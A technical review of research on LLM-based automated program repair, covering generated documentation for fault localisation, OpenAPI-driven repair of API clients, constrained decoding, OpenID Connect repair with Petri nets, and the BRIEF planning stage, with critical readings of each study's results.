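Most methods in this dataset had no comments. If 20% had comments as good as the ones GPT-3.5 wrote from the fixed code, and the comment-trained models did as well on them as in the experiment, CodeT5+ would match about 4.2% of the fixes overall, compared with 3.26% with no comments. DeepSeek-Coder would match about 6.6%, compared with 5.57%. Both estimates are generous, since many of the real comments were poor and later code changes can make a good comment wrong.

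Comments may still help with particular bugs, as in the Android example. A repair system should keep any existing comments, and it can weigh them against the tests and the code. Developers could also concentrate on writing the most useful comments, which describe behaviour that a reader would not guess from the code.

A model that writes the missing comments in a real project can only work from the current code, which contains the bug.

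### Using generated documentation to find the fault

*RepoRepair* uses generated documentation to decide which code to change, but not to write the patch.

1. DeepSeek-V3 reads the full source of every function and class, and describes its parameters, behaviour and use.
2. From those descriptions and the project's folder structure, the same model summarises each file and its role in the project.
3. An embedding search finds the 50 files whose summaries are most similar to the bug report. If the report contains screenshots, a model first describes the problem in words.
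4. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the summaries and picks the five most suspicious files.
5. It then reads the function descriptions for those files and picks the functions to change. If none seems relevant, the system picks files again.
6. The system removes unrelated functions from the chosen files. Claude writes a patch for each file from the remaining code and the bug report.
7. The system tests the patches separately and in combination. Of the combinations that pass, it keeps the one that changes the fewest files. If none passes, Claude tries again with more randomness.

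The system solved 137 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (45.7%) at a low average cost of $0.44, but ExpeRepair solved 60.3% with the same Claude model. On SWE-bench Multimodal, whose 517 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks often include screenshots, the system solved 192 (37.1%) at $0.56 each. This was the highest score in the comparison, slightly ahead of GUIRepair, which solved 186.

The Multimodal score is less convincing than it looks. Two projects, the mapping library OpenLayers and the diagram editor bpmn-js, account for 127 of *RepoRepair*'s 192 successes. *RepoRepair* passed the tests in 76 of the 79 OpenLayers tasks, but it picked all the files that the developers changed in only 45. In the 54 bpmn-js tasks, it passed the tests in 51 and picked all the files in 31. So across the two projects, at least 51 patches passed even though the system had missed a file that the developers changed.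 Some of these may be valid alternative fixes, but the tests may also be too weak. In the other ten projects, GUIRepair solved 73 tasks and *RepoRepair* solved 65.

### What the documentation contributed

To measure the effect of the documentation, the researchers removed it from steps 4 and 5, so Claude had to choose files by their paths. A choice counted as right if it included every file the developers had changed.

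| Benchmark and version | Right files | Right functions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, with documentation | 237 of 300 | 205 | 137 |
| Lite, without | 225 of 300 | 159 | 111 |
| Multimodal, with documentation | 309 of 517 | 273 | 192 |
| Multimodal, without | 180 of 517 | Step skipped | 136 |

On Lite, the documentation had little effect on file selection but a large effect on function selection. On Multimodal, it had a large effect on file selection. The version without documentation also skipped function selection there, so either change could have caused the drop in solved tasks.

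One Multimodal task shows how a summary can help. In Carbon, a library of interface components, a setting called `light` did not reach the list boxes. The word "listbox" suggests `ListBox.js`, and a rival system incorrectly patched that file. The fault was in `Dropdown.js`, which did not pass the setting on. The documentation connected the two components, and the system using it made the same fix as the developers.

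When a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the descriptions for the 114 Django tasks in Lite, the share of tasks solved fell from 58.8% to 34.2%, a loss of 28 tasks in one project. Removing the documentation caused a net loss of 26 tasks across all of Lite, so bad documentation may be worse than none. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the version without documentation still used the good summaries in step 3.

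### Summaries, file names and source code

The experiment compares summaries with file paths, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done better with the code itself. Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026) compared all three on SWE-bench Verified in *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder either the path, a generated summary or the source code for every file and asked for the five most relevant files. At least one correct file was among the five in 66.8% of tasks with paths, 73.6% with summaries and 72.1% with source code.

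The summaries did about as well as the code with about one-twentieth of the text, but the result depends on the model or search method used. Two smaller Qwen models did worse with summaries than with paths. A traditional keyword search found a correct file in 67.6% of tasks when it searched source code and 44.0% when it searched summaries, probably because bug reports often quote exact names that a summary leaves out.

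File names also contain a lot of information. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of a model to rank files, one from paths alone and the other from paths plus the first 50 lines of code. The two versions ranked a correct file first about equally often on SWE-bench Lite, at 55.7% and 57.0%. When they replaced the paths with meaningless labels, the scores fell to 0.3% and 39.7%. A good score for finding files may therefore reflect sensible file names more than understanding of the code. The version of *RepoRepair* without documentation also had the paths, so *RepoRepair*'s summaries did add something beyond file names.

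### Why the same text can't define the right behaviour

A description of faulty code can be good enough to find a bug because finding it mostly requires knowing what each part of the program is for. Most bugs affect a small part of a file, so a summary of `Dropdown.js` still identifies it as the code for dropdown menus even if the code fails to pass on one setting. But to write the fix, a model needs to know about that setting, which is the one thing the code handles incorrectly.

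A model that describes faulty code may report what the code does or what it seems meant to do. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) inserted small faults into programs and checked whether the models' summaries changed. They altered one program's `get_min` function to return the last element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. GPT-4 still wrote that the function returned the smallest element. This summary misdescribed the altered code but correctly stated its purpose, so it would help with a repair.

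Across 150 faults in programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change in 49.3% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 85.3%. More accurate models write better documentation, but when code is faulty, they will more often describe the fault as if it were intended, unless they also flag it as a mistake. GPT-5.2 did flag mistakes more often. Someone who has only the summary can't tell whether it describes the intended behaviour or the faulty one.

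In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), eight models summarised 164 short faulty functions and then rewrote each function from its name and summary, without seeing the code again. They fixed 38% on average, compared with 52% when they repaired the code directly. Hiding the code accounts for some of the difference. But the average rose to 57% when the researchers told the models that the code contained a bug that made a test fail. The warning led the models to look for the fault instead of describing it as normal behaviour.

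That works when the model can guess what the function should do, which is likely for short textbook problems. It worked much less well on functions the models had got wrong themselves, of which they fixed only 5.2% on average, even with the warning. Twist and Zhang attribute this to the summary often coming from the same misunderstanding as the faulty code.

A project's own rules are even harder to guess. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, built a small access-control program that applied its rules in the order it received them. It was meant to apply higher-priority rules first and, between rules of equal priority, to let a refusal override a permission. They asked a weak model to add a method that followed the intended behaviour. The model succeeded in all four attempts when given a handwritten description of it, but failed in all four when given documentation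 that a tool had generated from the code. The generated documentation accurately stated that the program applied rules in order and ignored priority.

Arman and Molybog also tested generated descriptions on real bug reports. In 11 SymPy tasks where an agent could not see the faulty file, detailed descriptions of it raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. The benefit disappeared when agents could read the code. In the largest test, with 58 tasks, an agent solved 33 from the bug report alone and 29 when it also had a short description of the file that needed fixing, a difference that is not statistically significant. The description should have made the task easier by identifying the right file, but otherwise it only restated code that the agent could already read.

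## API specifications and protocol standards

A description generated from faulty code tends to repeat the fault. API specifications avoid this problem when the bug is in a client, a program that calls someone else's service. The team that runs the service writes the specification, so it can't contain a mistake copied from the client.

### What an OpenAPI file contains

OpenAPI is the usual format for describing web APIs. An OpenAPI file lists a service's endpoints, each of which combines a web address with an HTTP method such as `GET` (fetch something) or `POST` (send something). For each endpoint, it lists the parameters a request can include and specifies where each one goes (the address, the headers or the body), its data type and whether it is required. It also describes the responses and how a client proves its identity.

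API specification files can be very long. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) worked with some that had more than 76,000 lines, and GitHub's file listed 523 endpoints.

Suppose a company runs a room-booking service, and a client contains this call:

```python
requests.post(API + "/bookings", json={"room": "B12"})
```

The service rejects it. The specification has this entry for the endpoint:

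```yaml
/bookings:
  post:
    requestBody:
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            required: [room, start]
            properties:
              room:  { type: string }
              start: { type: string, format: date-time }
              note:  { type: string }
```

The entry requires `room` and `start`, but the call sends only `room`. The repaired call adds the missing field:

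```python
requests.post(API + "/bookings", json={"room": "B12", "start": start_time})
```

A short program can find this fault by comparing two lists of names. A manual might express the same rule as "Tell us which room you want and when the booking begins", without giving the field's name. A language model would probably understand that sentence, but a simple program would not. OpenAPI files also have one entry per endpoint, so a retrieval system doesn't have to cut them into equal chunks.

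The entry does not show where the value of `start` should come from, so the repair model has to find `start_time` in the client's own code. A patch that always sent the same date would also satisfy the entry's schema, which defines the fields, but every booking would be for that date.

### How dcFix repairs a client

*Automated Program Repair Based on REST API Specifications Using Large Language Models* (Yamagishi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents dcFix, which applies this idea to real clients of REST APIs, the most common style of web API. dcFix works in four steps.

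1. dcFix takes the service's domain name from the specification and searches the client's code for text that contains it.
2. It traces how the program uses that text, which leads it to the code that sets the address, headers and body of each request.
3. It compares this code with the specification. The endpoint must exist, and the required headers and body fields must be present. If the specification lists particular values for a body field, dcFix checks those as well, but it never checks the values of headers.
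4. It gives a language model the faulty code and the part of the specification that the code fails to meet, and asks for a simple fix that leaves the program's structure alone.

The first three steps are ordinary program analysis, so the language model doesn't have to find the fault.

The researchers collected 31 misuses from GitHub, 21 in clients for Philips Hue lights and 10 in clients for SwitchBot home devices. Many came from a version change, including the Philips Hue cases, which are from commits that moved a client to addresses containing `/clip/v2`. The baseline prompt omitted the location of the fault and the unmet requirement. Each method had five attempts at each of the 27 misuses that dcFix detected, and a misuse counted as fixed if at least one attempt was correct.

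| Location of the fault | Misuses | Detected | Repaired by dcFix | Repaired by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 19 | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| Headers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Body | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 19 | 2 |

From start to finish, dcFix repaired 19 of 31 misuses, or 61%. Every program in the dataset contained a misuse, so the experiment couldn't measure how often dcFix raises false alarms on correct code.

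The baseline was weak because a model without the specification can succeed only if it remembers the current rules from training or guesses them. The result shows that the model needed help, but not whether the location or the requirement helped more. A stronger baseline would have given the model the right specification entry and left it to find the mismatch.

The paper's example of a successful repair also raises doubts about what counted as correct. Version 1.1 of the SwitchBot API requires three headers that an old client did not send: `sign`, `t` and `nonce`. The patch updates the version number in the address and adds the headers, but gives them the placeholder values `'signValue'`, `'tValue'` and `'nonceValue'`. SwitchBot would still reject the request, because it expects `sign` to be a signature computed with the user's secret key. dcFix's check would accept the placeholders, because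 it only looks for the headers' names. As printed, the patch also lacks a comma that Python needs, though this may be a typo in the paper.

Yamagishi and colleagues report that some repairs failed because the model had not seen the latest specification in training, and they suggest adding retrieval. *Database-Augmented RAG for Automated Repair of REST API Misuses* (2026) tests retrieval on SwitchBot and Fitbit clients, comparing 11 ways of organising the database. Separating the entries by API version and content type improved repairs, probably because entries for two versions of the same endpoint have nearly the same wording, and a similarity search can easily return the wrong one.

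### Blocking calls that the specification forbids

A specification can also restrict what a model can write. Language models produce text one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with assigned probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program checks the candidates against a set of rules and gives zero probability to any that would break them. In the booking example, once the model had written the method and address, it could use only `room`, `start` and `note` as field names, and it couldn't close the list until it had included `room` and `start`.

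Maninger and colleagues compared this method with retrieval. They wrote a program that turns any OpenAPI file into such rules. For retrieval, they stored each endpoint's entry separately and added to the prompt the five entries that best matched the task. The right entry was among the five in 95.2% of tasks.

The models wrote JavaScript calls for two sets of tasks. One had 395 synthetic tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, each with a short description, such as saving a certain project as a template. The other had 28 tasks that the researchers built from real code on GitHub. In one version of each task, the model wrote the whole call, and in the other, the prompt gave the right endpoint and the model added only the arguments. A call was correct if it produced exactly the expected request.

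The table shows the average share of correct calls for 24 open models, or 23 where constrained decoding was involved.

| Tasks | No help | Retrieval | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, whole call | 9% | 14% | 28% | 37% |
| Synthetic, arguments only | 26% | 25% | 57% | 48% |
| Real code, whole call | 40% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Real code, arguments only | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |

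Constrained decoding did better than retrieval in every row. Part of its lead in the first row comes from seven models that could not write a runnable call until the rules enforced the right syntax. The other 16 models average about 12%, 20%, 32% and 39%, so the order stays the same without those seven.

The paper mostly reports relative gains, which look much larger than the absolute ones. For whole calls in the synthetic tasks, it reports average gains of 100% for retrieval (113% in the introduction) and 209% for constrained decoding. These figures average each model's percentage change, so the weakest models have the most influence. StarCoder 1B, for example, rose from 3% to 22% with retrieval, which counts as a gain of 562%.

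Retrieval and constrained decoding both reduced the number of invented endpoints and parameters. When the models had to add arguments in the synthetic tasks without help, 39% of their calls contained something the specification did not allow. Retrieval lowered this to 15%, and constrained decoding lowered it to zero, which is guaranteed if its rules are correct.

### Why retrieval made some calls worse

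Retrieval mainly helped models choose an endpoint. When the prompt already contained the right one, that benefit disappeared, but retrieval still led models to use optional parameters that the task did not call for. These unneeded parameters were about twice as common with retrieval as without it.

Maninger and colleagues' main example is Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes responses easier for people to read. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in all five retrieved entries, and many models added it to their calls. The researchers suggest that models treat retrieved text as a hint about what to include.

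The average for adding arguments fell only from 26% to 25%, but results varied widely between models. Code Llama 13B fell from 26% to 5%, while StarCoder2 3B rose from 22% to 35%. The harm is clearer for models that already had constrained decoding. Adding retrieval lowered their average from 57% to 48%. The measure is strict because it counts a call with an unneeded `opt_pretty` as wrong, even though the call would usually still work.

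### What carries over to repair

In these tasks, a model wrote a new call from a description, whereas a repair model starts with an existing call that fails. Which result applies to repair depends on what is wrong with the call. If the service has moved or removed the endpoint, as in many of the dcFix cases, the model has to choose a new one, and retrieval may help. If only the arguments are wrong, the repair resembles the tasks in which retrieval gave almost no benefit.

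In the second case, a repair system can look up the exact entry for the endpoint in the faulty call instead of searching by similarity. Maninger and colleagues' system searched with the task description even when the endpoint was known, so at least four of the five entries it retrieved were irrelevant. Supplying only the right entry would probably reduce the side effect, although they didn't test this.

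The rules carry over more directly, because a patch that sends a forbidden field is wrong whatever the original bug was. But constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-4o. A repair system built on a closed model could instead check each finished patch against the specification and ask the model for another if it fails. Constrained decoding also slowed one model from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, though this was a prototype and faster implementations exist.

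Many calls were wrong even with perfect rules. In the synthetic tasks where models added only the arguments, 85% of calls generated with constrained decoding ran, but only 57% were correct. More than a quarter of the calls therefore ran and broke no rules but still made the wrong request. A repair system that stopped as soon as a patch met the specification would accept these errors.

### Earlier results with rare and common functions

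In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had already tested whether documentation can hurt. They used CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that call functions from the Amazon and Microsoft cloud libraries. They classed a function as rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and as common if it appeared more than 100 times. A call was valid if it used an acceptable function with arguments that the function accepts.

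The researchers deliberately used an unreliable search that returned the right page only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls.

| Use of documentation | Rare functions | Common functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.6% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| Always | 47.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| Only when the model seemed unsure | 55.4% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

For common functions, the model could already write the right call without documentation, and retrieving a wrong page caused errors. In the last row, the model first wrote a call. The system then retrieved documentation only if the function did not exist or the model had given part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. It retrieved documentation for 51% of rare functions and 3% of common ones.

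The study also tested which part of the documentation to supply, using the smaller StarCoder2-3B and a search that always found the right page. A prose description raised the share of valid calls from 42% to 53%, while a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 87%. At least part of the gap reflects content rather than format, because the description left out the arguments and the test measured whether the arguments were valid. The full documentation, which contained both, reached 89% but used 13 times as many tokens as the list.

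Later studies support the finding on rare functions. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) found that retrieved documentation improved models' use of four less common Python libraries by 83% to 220%. However, *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) found that four models still invented functions at an average rate of 44% when given a list of valid functions from the project they were working on.

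Models also make mistakes with functions that changed after their training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that two of the most common failures are omitting the updated function and using its old form. In one case, a model misspelled the rule `genz-malik` as `genz-malek` when calling a new SciPy function. A constraint built from the list of permitted names would have blocked the misspelling.

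### When the specification is a long prose standard

Many requirements have no machine-readable form. The documentation for OpenID Connect, the protocol behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", runs to hundreds of pages of English. It covers exchanges of several messages between a user, an application and a login provider. An application can send correctly formed messages and still be insecure because it skipped a check between them.

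Al Rahat, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs*, use an example based on a flaw in Pac4j, a Java security library. After a login, the application receives an ID token, a signed message that identifies the user. The token names the algorithm that signed it, and the value `none` means that it has no signature. The standard allows `none` only if the application asked for unsigned tokens when it registered. The faulty code accepted them without checking, so an attacker could write a token in someone else's name. The fix adds a condition:

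```java
// before
if (alg.equals("none")) validatePlain(token);
// after
if (alg.equals("none") && unsignedTokenAllowed) validatePlain(token);
```

The rule is one sentence in the standard, but a program can't look it up as it would a required field. Someone has to find the sentence and work out which code it applies to. The repair system AuthFix divides this work among people, a language model and a checker.

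1. A person translates the relevant part of the standard into a Petri net, which is a diagram of a process. Circles represent stages and boxes represent events. Markers show which stages the process has reached, and an event can happen only when every circle leading into it holds a marker. Events can also have conditions, such as the one on unsigned tokens.
2. GPT-3.5 reads the faulty function and the matching passage of the standard, and picks out suspicious lines.
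3. AuthFix turns those lines into templates with gaps, for example by adding an unspecified condition to an `if` statement.
4. It fills the gaps with variables and functions from the program and the protocol, trying the model's suggestions first.
5. It converts each candidate patch into a Petri net and compares it with the one from the standard. If the program can finish without completing the required stages, the patch fails. AuthFix then shows the model the path that went wrong and tries again.

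Petri nets suit this task because, unlike an OpenAPI entry for a single request, they represent the order of events, including events that happen at the same time.

AuthFix repaired 17 of 23 known bugs in OpenID Connect libraries, averaging about six minutes each. ThinkRepair, an earlier system that shows the model examples of past fixes, repaired 7. A language model that received the faulty code and the matching passage of the standard repaired 4.

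That last comparison is close to the one missing from the dcFix experiment. It suggests that the right passage is not enough when the rule is in prose. But GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and current models would probably repair more bugs from the text alone. AuthFix could also try many patches and learn from the failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Petri nets contributed.

AuthFix failed on six repairs because it could not build the code they needed. Some required values from inside encoded registration messages, and others required keys that the program would have to fetch from another address.

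Developers had published their own patches for 14 of the 17 repaired bugs, and AuthFix's patches were equivalent for 10 of them. (The paper gives the total as 15 in one place, but its table and its figure of 71.4% both imply 14.) The other four used fixed values where the developers' code got them from the user's session or another function. The placeholders in the SwitchBot patch have the same weakness, but it matters more here because two of the four patches were for cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. The usual defence is an unpredictable value tied to the session. A fixed value would provide little protection, so it's doubtful that these two patches should count as correct.

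The checker can only enforce rules encoded in the Petri net, and it ignores program actions that have no counterpart there. Building the nets took an average of 3.5 hours for each of the protocol's three login flows and required expertise in both the protocol and formal modelling. That effort is reasonable for a standard that thousands of programs implement, since everyone can reuse the nets, but it would be harder to justify for an internal service with two clients.

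### What the schema leaves out

Some rules in machine-readable specifications appear only in prose. For example, the description of the `maxResults` parameter in Google Calendar's API limits it to 250. OpenAPI lets the provider state this limit in the schema, but the API's OpenAPI file doesn't, so a program that reads only the schema would accept a request for 5,000 results. The schema can also disagree with the provider's documentation. *From REST to MCP* (2025) describes SpecFix, a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to find such differences and correct the specification.

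Other mistakes are about meaning. For example, the booking client might send a meeting's end time as `start`. The value has the right type and format, so neither dcFix nor constrained decoding would flag it. A language model might detect the mistake from the variable's name, and a test with a known meeting would catch it. When a call uses variables, constrained decoding also can't control their values, because its rules cover only the call and not the earlier code that set them.

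OpenAPI specifications also mostly omit the order of calls, because each entry normally describes one request and its responses. If the booking service required clients to reserve a room before confirming it, a client that confirmed first could still send two valid requests. To find that bug, a repair system would need a description of the whole process, such as a tutorial, a prose standard or a model like AuthFix's.

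Language models can't be relied on to work out the order of API calls themselves. *Live API-Bench* (Elder et al., 2026) tested ten models on questions that required a sequence of API calls, with more than 2,500 functions to choose from. The models completed between 7% and 47% of the tasks, and agents that could see the result of each call reached about 50%. The tasks didn't involve fixing code, and models could also fail by choosing the wrong function or passing the wrong value, so the scores give only a rough idea of how much trouble the order alone would cause in a repair.

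## Writing out the intended behaviour before patching

AuthFix needs a person to spend hours turning a standard into a formal model. A less laborious approach is to have a language model write out, in ordinary sentences, what the faulty code should do and how it fails to do it. The repair system then writes its patch from that statement.

Writing a statement of the intended behaviour first could help because the model has to combine scattered evidence before it changes any code, and a person or a second model call can check the statement before a patch exists. However, a wrong statement could misdirect every later attempt.

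### How BRIEF writes and checks a plan

BRIEF adds a planning stage in front of an existing repair system.

1. It gathers three kinds of evidence about the faulty method: documentation, failing tests with their error output, and code. The code includes the method, its class, other methods with the same name and some of the places that use the method.
2. A language model turns this evidence into a repair plan with seven fields.
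3. The same model checks the plan against the evidence in a separate call, without seeing the reasoning that produced the plan.
4. If the plan fails, the model revises it using the feedback from the check. BRIEF allows three rounds of checking.
5. The repair system receives the accepted plan, then writes and tests patches in its usual way. If no plan passes, BRIEF discards the last one and the repair system works without a plan.

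A plan has to pass four tests:

- **Grounding:** the evidence supports each claim in the plan.
- **Target consistency:** the places the plan wants to change, and the faults it describes there, match the code.
- **Coverage:** the plan deals with every failing test and every relevant requirement in the evidence.
- **Concreteness:** the plan leaves no important decision open, such as a choice between two fixes.

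For one Closure compiler bug, the first plan mentioned a call that did not appear in the source, misreported a type from the error output and covered only one of the two failing tests. The assessor caught all three mistakes, and the revised plan passed.

Su and colleagues chose the limit of three rounds after a small pilot. The third round still produced accepted plans for 10% of the bugs, while the fourth, fifth and sixth added 1.7%, 1.7% and none.

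### From a comment to a fix

Su and colleagues' main example is Cli-30, a bug in the Java library Apache Commons CLI, which reads command-line options. Some options belong to a group from which a user may select only one. A program can also supply options through a list of properties.

In the failing test, the command line selects option `a` and the properties supply option `b` from the same group. The library should keep `a`, but `handleProperties()` tries to select `b` as well, which causes an `AlreadySelectedException`. A comment inside the method describes a check for whether another option in the group has already been selected, but the code has no such check.

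The table paraphrases BRIEF's plan for this bug.

| Field | What it contains | Entry for Cli-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The method's goal | Read the properties without disturbing a group's existing selection |
| Documentation constraints | Requirements from the documentation | Check whether another member of the group is already selected |
| Code violations | Where the code breaks those requirements | The check is missing, so the conflicting option reaches `handleOption()` |
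| Test expectations | What each failing test expects | Option `a` stays selected when the properties supply `b` |
| Rules | Conditions that the patch must satisfy | A property must not select a second member of a group |
| Fix targets | Where behaviour has to change | Just after the method looks up the option |
| Fix direction | Whether to add, remove or modify code | Add the missing check |

The last field is there because language models tend to add code even when a fix requires deleting some. Here, adding code is right. In simplified form, the fix is:

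```java
// before
if (!cmd.hasOption(option)) { ... }
// after
if (!cmd.hasOption(option) && !groupHasSelection) { ... }
```

RepairAgent used up its budget on this bug without producing a correct patch, but produced one when given the plan. It could read the comment in both runs because the comment is in the faulty method's body. This suggests that the plan helped RepairAgent use evidence it already had, although one run of each version can't rule out luck.

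It is also unclear whether the comment predates the fix. In the current Apache Commons code, the same comment sits directly above the lines that perform the check. Defects4J creates its buggy versions by reversing the fix in the fixed code, according to its *Patch Minimization Guide*. If the developers added the comment as part of the fix and the reversal removed only the code, the comment would remain in the buggy version.

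That would explain why the comment describes a check that isn't there, though a developer could also have written the comment first and forgotten to add the check. The project's history would show which happened. If the comment did come from the fix, the documentation revealed the answer, as the generated comments in Vitale and colleagues' experiment may have done. Su and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and it could affect other bugs in Defects4J too.

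### Results on 835 older bugs

Su and colleagues tested BRIEF with two repair systems, RepairAgent and ReinFix, and two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-6-Luna. ReinFix gives the model details of the surrounding code and examples of similar past fixes. Each combination of system and model had the same budget with and without BRIEF. The researchers compared the plausible patches with the developers' fixes and manually checked any that differed.

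| Repair system and model | Correct without BRIEF | Correct with BRIEF | Plausible without BRIEF | Plausible with BRIEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 204 | 77 | 238 |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | 59 | 256 | 74 | 336 |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 192 | 309 | 288 | 385 |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | 203 | 327 | 293 | 407 |

These gains are far too large to be chance, even though the researchers ran each version only once. With ReinFix, the share of plausible patches that were correct also rose, from about two-thirds to 80%. With RepairAgent, it stayed at 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fell slightly for GPT-6-Luna, from 80% to 76%. The plans therefore increased the number of correct patches in every case, but did not always make a plausible patch more likely to be correct.

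Planning also lowered the average cost per bug with GPT-6-Luna, from $0.143 to $0.057 for RepairAgent and from $0.080 to $0.042 for ReinFix. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the cost hardly changed.

The size of BRIEF's gains depends on weak baselines. In Su and colleagues' runs without BRIEF, RepairAgent fixed at most 66 bugs and ReinFix at most 203. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists higher published results on a nearly identical set of 829 bugs, with 164 correct fixes for RepairAgent and 291 for ReinFix, even though both used older models.

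The reason for the difference is unclear, since the settings and budgets may have differed as well as the models. BRIEF's lead over the published totals is smaller, at 40 to 92 bugs for RepairAgent and 18 to 36 for ReinFix. The reported 334% gain for RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna therefore reflects the low baseline as much as BRIEF's own effect.

BRIEF also receives the location of the fault as input. The comparison is fair because the versions without BRIEF had the same information, but someone repairing a new bug would have to find the faulty method first. If they picked the wrong one, BRIEF would collect the wrong comments and could write a well-supported plan for code that needs no change.

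### Results on 41 newer bugs

Defects4J has been public for years, so its fixes may be in models' training data. Su and colleagues therefore also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 41 Java bugs that appeared after the model's release. With BRIEF, correct repairs rose from 5 to 8 for RepairAgent and from 13 to 16 for ReinFix.

The researchers conclude that leaked fixes had little effect on their main results, but the evidence for this is weak. For RepairAgent, the relative gain fell from 209% on Defects4J to 60%, and for ReinFix it fell from 61% to 23%. Three extra repairs are also too few to rule out chance. Even if BRIEF lost none of the bugs that a repair system fixed alone, all three differences would favour BRIEF one time in eight if it had no effect.

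The gain may be smaller because the newer bugs are harder or their methods have poorer comments. Another possible cause is that these bugs come from a benchmark in the SWE-bench family, which uses the real code from before each fix and so excludes comments added with the fix.

### What the documentation contributed

Su and colleagues removed parts of BRIEF to see which ones mattered. They did this only for RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna.

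| Version | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| RepairAgent alone | 59 |
| With the raw evidence | 127 |
| With an unchecked plan | 216 |
| With a checked plan (full BRIEF) | 256 |
| Full BRIEF without documentation | 113 |
| Full BRIEF without code context | 91 |
| Full BRIEF without failing tests | 82 |

Without documentation, BRIEF fixed 143 fewer bugs. It did worse than RepairAgent did when given the raw evidence and no plan, so a checked plan did not make up for the missing text. Documentation mattered less than the failing tests or the code. The three sources depend on one another, since the losses from removing each one add up to 482 bugs, while BRIEF's whole gain over RepairAgent alone is 197.

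BRIEF uses "documentation" in a narrow sense that includes the comments on and inside the faulty method. It extracts details such as parameter limits, documented return values and boundary cases from these comments. The experiment is best read as evidence about comments, since it didn't test whether a system can find the right page in a manual. Any comments left over from the fixes would inflate the result.

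The drop from 256 to 113 may also have occurred because the assessor rejected more plans without documentation, leaving RepairAgent to work alone on more bugs. Su and colleagues don't report how many plans passed in the version without documentation, but their token counts allow a rough estimate.

In the full system, a bug with an accepted plan used about 200,000 input tokens. A bug without one used about 1,001,000, because RepairAgent alone read far more. The version without documentation averaged about 325,000. If bugs with accepted plans used at least as many tokens as before, then the share *r* of bugs without a plan satisfies:

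1,001,000*r* + 200,000(1 − *r*) ≤ 325,000

By this estimate, at most about 16% of the bugs, or 130, had no plan, compared with 22 in the full system. At the average success rates with and without a plan, the 108 additional bugs without plans would account for only about 26 of the lost repairs. The number of output tokens barely changed, which suggests that the true share without plans was even lower. So most of the 143 lost repairs probably came from worse plans, and only a few from missing ones.

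### What the plan and the checks contributed

The largest gain in the table, 89 more correct repairs, came from moving from the raw evidence to an unchecked plan. Su and colleagues attribute this gain to the plan's structure. But writing a plan also requires the model to work out what is wrong and where to change it, so the gain may come from this extra reasoning, whatever its format. The researchers could have tested this by having the model write an unstructured diagnosis of about the same length.

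The benefit of the checks is less certain. In the full system, 214 of the 256 correct repairs used plans that passed in the first round, so the checks hadn't changed those plans. The version with unchecked plans fixed 216 bugs. If first drafts were equally good in both runs, the 238 drafts that the assessor would have rejected led to only about 2 correct repairs without revision, compared with 42 with revision.

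That number is suspiciously low, since RepairAgent alone would fix about 17 of 238 bugs at its average rate. These bugs are probably harder than average, but to explain the number, the rejected drafts would still have to be worse than no plan. More likely, some of the 40 extra repairs came from normal variation between runs. Repeating the runs would show how many.

### Accepted plans and correct patches

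A plan that passes all four of the assessor's tests can still lead to a wrong patch. With GPT-6-Luna, the assessor accepted plans for 813 of the 835 bugs, but RepairAgent fixed only 256 correctly. Another 80 patches passed every test but were wrong. The table shows how often accepted plans led to correct repairs, by the round in which they passed.

| Plan accepted | DeepSeek-V3.2: bugs | Correct repairs | GPT-6-Luna: bugs | Correct repairs |
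|---|---|---|---|---|
| In round 1 | 120 | 92 (77%) | 597 | 214 (36%) |
| In round 2 | 76 | 45 (59%) | 174 | 36 (21%) |
| In round 3 | 50 | 22 (44%) | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| Never | 589 | 45 (8%) | 22 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 assessed plans much more strictly than GPT-6-Luna, and the plans it accepted led to correct repairs about twice as often. However, this strictness left 589 bugs without a plan. Some of the rejected plans might have helped, but the researchers tested unchecked plans only with GPT-6-Luna, which rejected very few.

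With both models, plans that took more rounds to pass led to fewer correct repairs. Harder bugs probably need more rounds. A revision can also fix the problems the assessor flagged without describing the intended behaviour correctly.

The same model writes the plan and checks it, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the two calls may share blind spots. A model that misreads a comment when writing the plan may well misread it again during the check. A different model might catch more of these errors, but the researchers didn't try one.

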